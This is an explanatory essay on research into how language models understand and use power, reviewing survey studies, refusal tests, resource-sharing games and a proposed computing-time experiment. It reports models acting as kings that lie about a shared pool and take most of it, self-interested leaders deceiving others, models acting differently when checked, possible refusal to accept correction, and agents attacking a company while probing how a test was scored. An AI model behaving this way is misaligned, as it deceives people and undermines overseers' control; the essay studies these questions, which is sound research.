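Researchers can test how learned views of power affect behavior more directly in language models than in people. A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting one piece of text after another. Researchers can ask it the same question a thousand times, change a single word of its instructions, or train two copies on different texts. This comes closer than any study of people could to raising the same person twice, once to see power as a responsibility and once to see it as an entitlement. The results also matter in practice, because companies now use such models as agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and could be asked, for example, to divide a bonus fund.

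A model might be able to describe power both as responsibility and as entitlement, and it might favor one of these ideas when nobody asks for either. These answers would not show that the model acts on the ideas it expresses once it controls something other people care about. Researchers know much more about models' answers than about their behavior.

### From text to a character

Developers first train a model to predict text from a large collection of books, articles and websites. Suppose one text reads "Now that she ran the department, she owed her staff a fair hearing", and another reads "Now that she ran the department, she owed herself a decent bonus". To predict both endings well, the model has to infer from the surrounding text what kind of writer or character is involved. It can learn both meanings of power this way, as responsibility and as entitlement, without favouring either.

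In a second stage, developers train the model towards answers that people or other models have rated highly. Many also write a description of the character they want and train the model to fit it. A rater who compares "I would make sure everyone got a fair share" with "I would start with my own share" will nearly always prefer the first. This stage therefore probably makes models more likely to describe power as responsibility, whichever meaning was more common in the original text. Human managers also have reasons to describe power as service, but training directly adjusts the model to make such answers more likely.

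Developers also address power in their written principles. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic does not want its models to help concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI does not want its models to erode civic participation. These principles limit the power that a model helps people gain, but they do not settle what a model owes to others when it legitimately controls a fund.

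Training on preferred answers may also leave some human habits in place. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that models given high status in a conversation were more persuasive, while those given low status complied with harmful requests more often. Training on preferred answers did not significantly alter either effect. A model could therefore learn to give answers that favor responsibility and still reproduce how people talk to those above and below them. But these habits need not reflect a view of power, since someone can defer to her boss without any particular view of what a boss's power is for.

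### Playing an American and a Chinese person

If models have learned what different societies think about rank, they should be able to answer questions as people from those societies would. *Unveiling Cultural Cognition in AI* (Tang, Zeng and Dong, 2025) gave 11 models a 32-item questionnaire on the four types of individualism and collectivism. The models answered first as themselves and then as people from various countries. The table shows how many models gave the American character the higher score on each type, and how many gave it to the Chinese character.

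| Orientation | American higher | Chinese higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal individualism | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Vertical individualism | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Horizontal collectivism | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Vertical collectivism | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Only the last row shows a clear pattern. The models portrayed Chinese people as more deferential to their groups than Americans, which is the most familiar stereotype about China. They did not portray Americans as more eager to win status, although the United States is the standard example of vertical individualism. Tang and colleagues conclude that most models also made Western characters more independent, but their scores for Americans and Chinese people barely support this.

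When the models answered as themselves, their answers were no easier to match with a culture. ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored higher on individualism (73.8 out of 100) than on collectivism (60.0). Two OpenAI models differed sharply, with GPT-4o mini scoring 39 out of 40 on horizontal collectivism and 20 on vertical individualism, and GPT-4o scoring 26 and 28. If Torelli and Shavitt's theory applied to models, GPT-4o mini should treat power as a means of helping others and GPT-4o should lean slightly towards treating it as prestige, but nobody has tested this.

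The reasons models give while playing games are more direct evidence that they can express both meanings of power. In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), one model playing king held back because taking more would "shatter the cooperative norm", while another took nearly everything "to maximise my payoff".

### The same question in English and Chinese

Bilingual people sometimes answer questionnaires differently in their two languages, and models might do the same, because they learned each language from different texts. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose between pairs of circles whose overlap showed how close a person is to family or colleagues. They answered each measure 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese,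 according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025).

Both models gave more interdependent answers in Chinese. In Chinese, GPT was also more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about "your family's future" over one about "your future". When Lu and colleagues told the models in English to answer as a Chinese person, the models' answers moved closer to those they had given in Chinese.

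Under Zhong and colleagues' theory, a more interdependent view of the self should lead to a view of power as responsibility. A department head who asks a model for advice in Chinese might then get advice that emphasizes duties more than the same request in English would. But none of the measures concerned power, and even in people it is doubtful that interdependence leads to seeing power as responsibility.

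Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute the result itself because Lu and colleagues used only 4 to 12 items for each task. Asking a model the same few questions a hundred times shows reliably how it answers those questions, but not how it would answer others, and one oddly translated item can affect the whole result. Sun and Wang wrote new questions, with 30 to 60 in each main experiment, and put them to eight models in both languages. The language had a negligible effect overall, though GPT's answers depended on it in two tasks and ERNIE's in one.

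Their replication also has weaknesses. In one experiment, they asked the models to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had found that this instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it could have hidden the difference the replication was meant to detect. The models also had to justify each answer. But the other experiments avoid the problem with the instruction, and a deep cultural tendency should still appear when models are asked new questions on the same subject.

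Models' responses to requests for power are also evidence against a simple difference between languages. Martorell and colleagues gave models the same requests in eight languages, including English, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. Individual models refused much more often in some languages than in others, but those languages varied from model to model, so the differences largely cancelled out across models. The same happened with requests unrelated to power.

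### Whose survey answers models resemble

Researchers have also compared models with people in national surveys. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) found that five GPT models gave answers like those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Which Humans?* reports that the more a society differs from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ones, the less models resemble its people (a correlation of −0.70).

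Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the comparison with 12 models and 88 countries. They used ten survey questions, including one about respect for authority, to place each model on a map with two axes, one running from concern with survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. Two models refused to answer too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including those developed in China, all fell in the self-expressive half. Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was at (3.38, −0.60), not far from GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18).

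Nguyen and Ahmad then measured how much of each model's answer was noise. They repeated the questions, reworded the instructions in 30 ways, and calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across rewordings) / spread between models

Suppose a model's answers to one question vary by 0.2 points when the question is repeated and by 0.6 when it is reworded, while different models' answers vary by 0.5. The ratio of the first two combined to the third is 1.6, so a single answer is weak evidence of how this model differs from the rest. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that could be analysed. Switching from a neutral tone to a friendly or combative one moved one model by 2.41 units on the map, about the distance between some countries.

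A high ratio undermines any claim that one model is more Chinese or more Scandinavian than another, but it does not undermine the general lean towards Western answers. The denominator is the spread between models, not between human cultures, so the ratio will be high if all the models give similar Western answers.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They then reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. Such changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the models' answers are a poor guide to a society's views.

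Even if a model consistently leaned toward Western values, that would not show how it understands power. Norwegians and Americans both value self-expression, but Torelli and Shavitt found little interest in prestige among Norwegians. Tests that do mention power often measure whether a model wants it. *DISCO* (2025), for example, uses a four-point scale that gives the highest score to a model that would pursue power without considering ethical risks and the lowest to one that rejects it. A model that accepts more power on ethical conditions scores 3 whether it would use the power to look after people or merely to do its own work within the rules, so the scale does not show what the model thinks power is for.

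### Requests to gain or take power

Martorell and colleagues came closer to measuring how models act by testing whom they will help. They wrote 576 requests in which a user wants to gain power, take it from somebody, or make somebody else lose it. For example, a user might want a promotion that would displace the person above them. No request mentioned a particular method, so a model could not refuse because the method was wrong. The researchers added 192 control requests that shift no power but might be refused for other reasons, and gave all the requests to 24 models, half from the United States and half from China.

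| What the user wants | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| To gain power that nobody else loses | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| To gain power by taking it from someone | 23.6% |
| Something that shifts no power (control) | 20.3% |

Of the three kinds of power-related request, all 24 models refused power grabs most often, then requests to weaken someone else, then requests to gain power without taking it from anyone. The average refusal rate for power grabs was about six percentage points higher than the other two rates combined. It rose from 13.8% when the user would take power from an individual to 41.3% when the target was a society. Models that had learned only that power belongs to whoever can get it should not make these distinctions.

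The results fit a norm against taking power from others better than a norm about looking after people. A model acting as a head who already controls a bonus fund could follow the first norm strictly and still divide the fund in its own favour, because doing so takes no power from anybody. The models also lost nothing by refusing, and they still helped with about three-quarters of the power grabs.

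The developer's country made no detectable difference to refusals overall, although the gap between American and Chinese models was larger for requests about power than for the controls. When a user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that the models would refuse to help with a power grab roughly doubled. This may reassure people who fear that AI systems will help one another gain power, but an AI agent seeking help could leave out that it was an AI.

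### Models as kings

Borah gave models power of their own. Four copies of the same model shared a pool that started at 120 dollars and played for up to 12 rounds. After each round, whatever remained in the pool doubled, up to a maximum of 120, but the pool collapsed if less than 12 dollars was left. Each player's payoff in a round was:

payoff = amount taken / 3 + amount left in the pool / 4

For every three dollars a player took, that player therefore received one dollar, but all four players, including the taker, lost 75 cents each. The taker gained 25 cents overall, while the other three lost a total of $2.25.

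In the equal version, all four players chose at the same time, and each could take up to 30 dollars. In the "boss" version, one player chose after seeing what the others had taken. In the "king" version, that player could also take everything that remained. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, out of five runs for each model, and how much the king took in the first round.

| Model | Equal power | With a boss | With a king | King's first take |
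|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | $17.40 |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | $12.60 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | $25.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | $60.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | $72.60 |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | $28.80 |

These figures look like good evidence for the universal view. The same model that shared well among equals took much more when one copy had power over the rest, and GPT-5 kept the pool going as a boss but not once the limit was removed. GPT-4o-mini emptied the pool almost at once as king, even though it always identified a sustainable amount when Borah tested it separately, so ignorance does not explain the collapses.

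But models in the same position behaved very differently. GPT-4o's and Gemini-3.1-Flash's kings kept the pool alive in every run, so holding power does not by itself explain why other kings failed.

Borah notes that GPT-4o's first take was close to the $18.16 average among 19 human kings in an earlier experiment. This comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the human kings played only once and had no later rounds to save the pool for, whereas the models had eleven more.

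The last round is a better test, because restraint no longer earns the king future income. In the runs Borah plots, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little in the early rounds and a large share in the final one. A king who felt responsible for the peasants would have had as much reason to leave them something in round 12 as in round 2. The timing suggests that these kings were mainly protecting the pool, and perhaps their own later earnings.

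When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names such as "Agent D" and "Agent A", neither of the two models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, behaved noticeably differently. So the stories about greedy kings in their training text probably do not explain the results. This is weak evidence against the idea that models act on the cultural meaning of a title, though a title doesn't specify what its holder's power is for. Every player was a copy of the same model, and all the instructions were in English, so the game could not test for differences between languages.

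### Managers who want to stay in office

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, built a game closer to Kipnis's simulated workplace. Five models each received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. One of the five was the manager and could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token the manager spent took three tokens from a worker as punishment or gave a worker three as a reward. In most versions the players elected their manager every five rounds and could send one another private messages.

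The researchers then paid some managers a salary of five tokens a round and counted private offers to trade favours for votes. The table gives the number of offers per 100 turns.

| Model | No salary | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Five of the six models traded more favours when the office came with a salary. This isn't clear evidence of corruption, because the instructions told each model to maximise its own total earnings, and a model that bargained for the salary was following them. The result shows how readily models pursue a goal once they have one, as the combined view predicts people do, but not which goal they would choose themselves.

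The deals were not clearly abusive either. When Seyedin and colleagues compared types of manager, groups managed by Claude, which offered many of the deals, earned as much as any other group or more. GPT-4o offered no deals and contributed reliably as a worker, but it was a weaker manager and rarely used its rewards and punishments. The difference between the two models resembles McClelland and Burnham's distinction between wanting influence and wanting to be agreeable.

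Seyedin and colleagues ran only five trials of each setup and report no measure of variation, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Borah also used only five runs per model. Most of the models in both studies are older than those available by late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Talk of duty

Models sometimes act differently from the values they state, just as a department head who speaks of duty may keep most of the fund. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values that six models stated with the actions they chose in concrete situations. The two matched poorly, and the size of the gap depended on the value, the culture and the topic.

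*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested 4,941 scenarios and found that the gap between models' stated values and their replies remained even when the models reasoned about their values first. Checking and rewriting the finished reply worked more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. However, these studies mostly compare text with other text, and few of the replies decided what anybody received.

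Borah's game makes it possible to compare how models reason with how they act when they hold power. Two people read samples of the models' reasoning and judged whether each was concerned with everyone's welfare or only with the player's own payoff. They judged 90% of the samples from GPT-4o's kings to be concerned with everyone's welfare, and those kings mostly acted accordingly until the last round. The figure for Llama-3.3-70B's kings was 57%, yet they took 60 dollars in the first round. Each percentage rests on only about ten samples, and samples from early rounds do little to explain why GPT-4o's kings took money for themselves in the last round.

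In another version, the king announced the size of the pool before the peasants decided, and could lie. GPT-4o's kings gave a false figure in all 40 rounds. Most of the models' false figures were too low. A king might understate the pool to protect it, by encouraging the peasants to take less, but this also leaves more for the king. GPT-4o's kings took a larger share of what remained than before (48%, compared with 30%), and the pool survived in only three runs out of five.

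AI systems can also do the opposite, talking responsibly while acting selfishly. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), players had to maintain a shared settlement while collecting points for themselves. The researchers made one player the leader and varied how much it cared about others. Groups survived least often under the more generous leaders. Self-interested leaders kept the settlement going by urging everyone else to spend on upkeep while they collected points themselves. Their messages did not always match their actions. They would have seemed responsible to anyone who judged them by their speeches or by whether the group survived.

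### A bonus fund for language models

None of these studies tests whether models that describe power as a responsibility use it differently from models that describe it as an entitlement. Researchers could adapt the human experiments to test this.

The word-recognition experiment would be easy to adapt, because researchers can read off the probability that many models give to each possible next word and don't need to time anyone's reactions. With E for entitlement words such as "deserve" and R for responsibility words such as "duty", they could calculate:

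lean towards entitlement = log [P(E after "power") / P(E after "paper")] − log [P(R after "power") / P(R after "paper")]

If "power" makes a model four times as likely to produce "deserve" as "paper" does, but only twice as likely to produce "duty", its lean toward entitlement is log 4 − log 2, which is positive. Repeating the measurement in Korean and English would show whether the associations differ between languages. As with people, it would not show whether the model acts on them.

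To test whether models act on these meanings, researchers could use the dictator game. As *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) explains, the other player has no say, so any gift must come from something other than strategy. The prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) describe a model as a "generous" or an "egoistic" decision maker and ask it to divide 100 dollars, which practically tells it how much to give. The job descriptions that De Wit and colleagues gave their team captains would be better, because calling a decision someone's task or liberty does not indicate whom to favour.

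Some evidence suggests that such a mild change could work. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models which reason before answering gave away more in a dictator game after researchers induced sadness, as sad people tend to do. Other models responded less consistently.

A model asked to divide 100 dollars gives up nothing by being generous, because it has no use for the money. It should instead divide something that affects a goal it already has. Researchers could put one agent in charge of dividing 60,000 units of computing time among twelve agents, itself included, each with work to finish. An equal split would give each agent 5,000 units, and every extra unit the agent in charge kept would make another agent's work harder. In some runs, researchers would tell the agent in charge that dividing the time was its task. In others, they would tell it that it was free to divide the time,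 and in the rest they would say neither. In half the runs of each type, they would also tell it that someone would review the split, and in the other half that nobody would.

As in the test proposed for Seoul and Chicago, researchers could identify the model's default by seeing which of the other two groups the heads given neither description resembled. If these heads had spoken of duty when asked about power but kept 20,000 units when nobody was checking, their answers would be a poor guide to their behavior. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment in dozens of wordings, since Nguyen and Ahmad found that tone alone can change a model's answers substantially. They should also disguise the experiment, because dictator games are probably in the models' training data and the models may give the answer expected of a decent participant.

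Researchers could also run an experiment on models that nobody could run on people. They could train one copy of a model on stories in which bosses look after their staff and another on stories in which bosses take what they want, keeping everything else the same. If the two copies then divided the computing time differently, without any reminder, this would show that a learned meaning of power had changed their conduct, which comparisons of Seoul and Chicago can't establish.

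### Whether corruption by power carries over

Language models did not inherit the desire for rank that the universal view starts from. If that inheritance is why people misuse power, a model might not misuse it in the same way. If the cultural view is right that conduct follows from a learned meaning, developers could try to choose the meaning a model learns, which no society can do reliably with its children. They could also test thousands of copies before putting any of them in charge of a fund. The kings that sustained the pool for most of the game give some support to the hope that models can hold power responsibly.

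The main difficulty is that models learned about power from people who do have the inheritance. Their training text includes many of these people's excuses for taking the largest share, and a few words from a user can lead a model to repeat one. Even a model that speaks of responsibility by default may pursue its own earnings when an employer tells it to, as the managers in Seyedin and colleagues' game did. Developers can train against this, but they mostly see what a model says and does when somebody is checking.

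A model that acted on a sense of responsibility could still do harm. It might withhold information from people for their own good, or refuse to hand back a task because it judged that nobody else would do it well. Human leaders do both. A developer who wants a model to accept correction would have to teach it that using power responsibly includes giving it up.

An AI system may cause harm without holding any view of power. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed to be trying mainly to learn how a test was scored. An agent can pursue a goal like that without thinking that it deserves anything or that anyone depends on it. Teaching it that power is a duty would help only if it also recognised that breaking into a company's computers is a use of power over other people.
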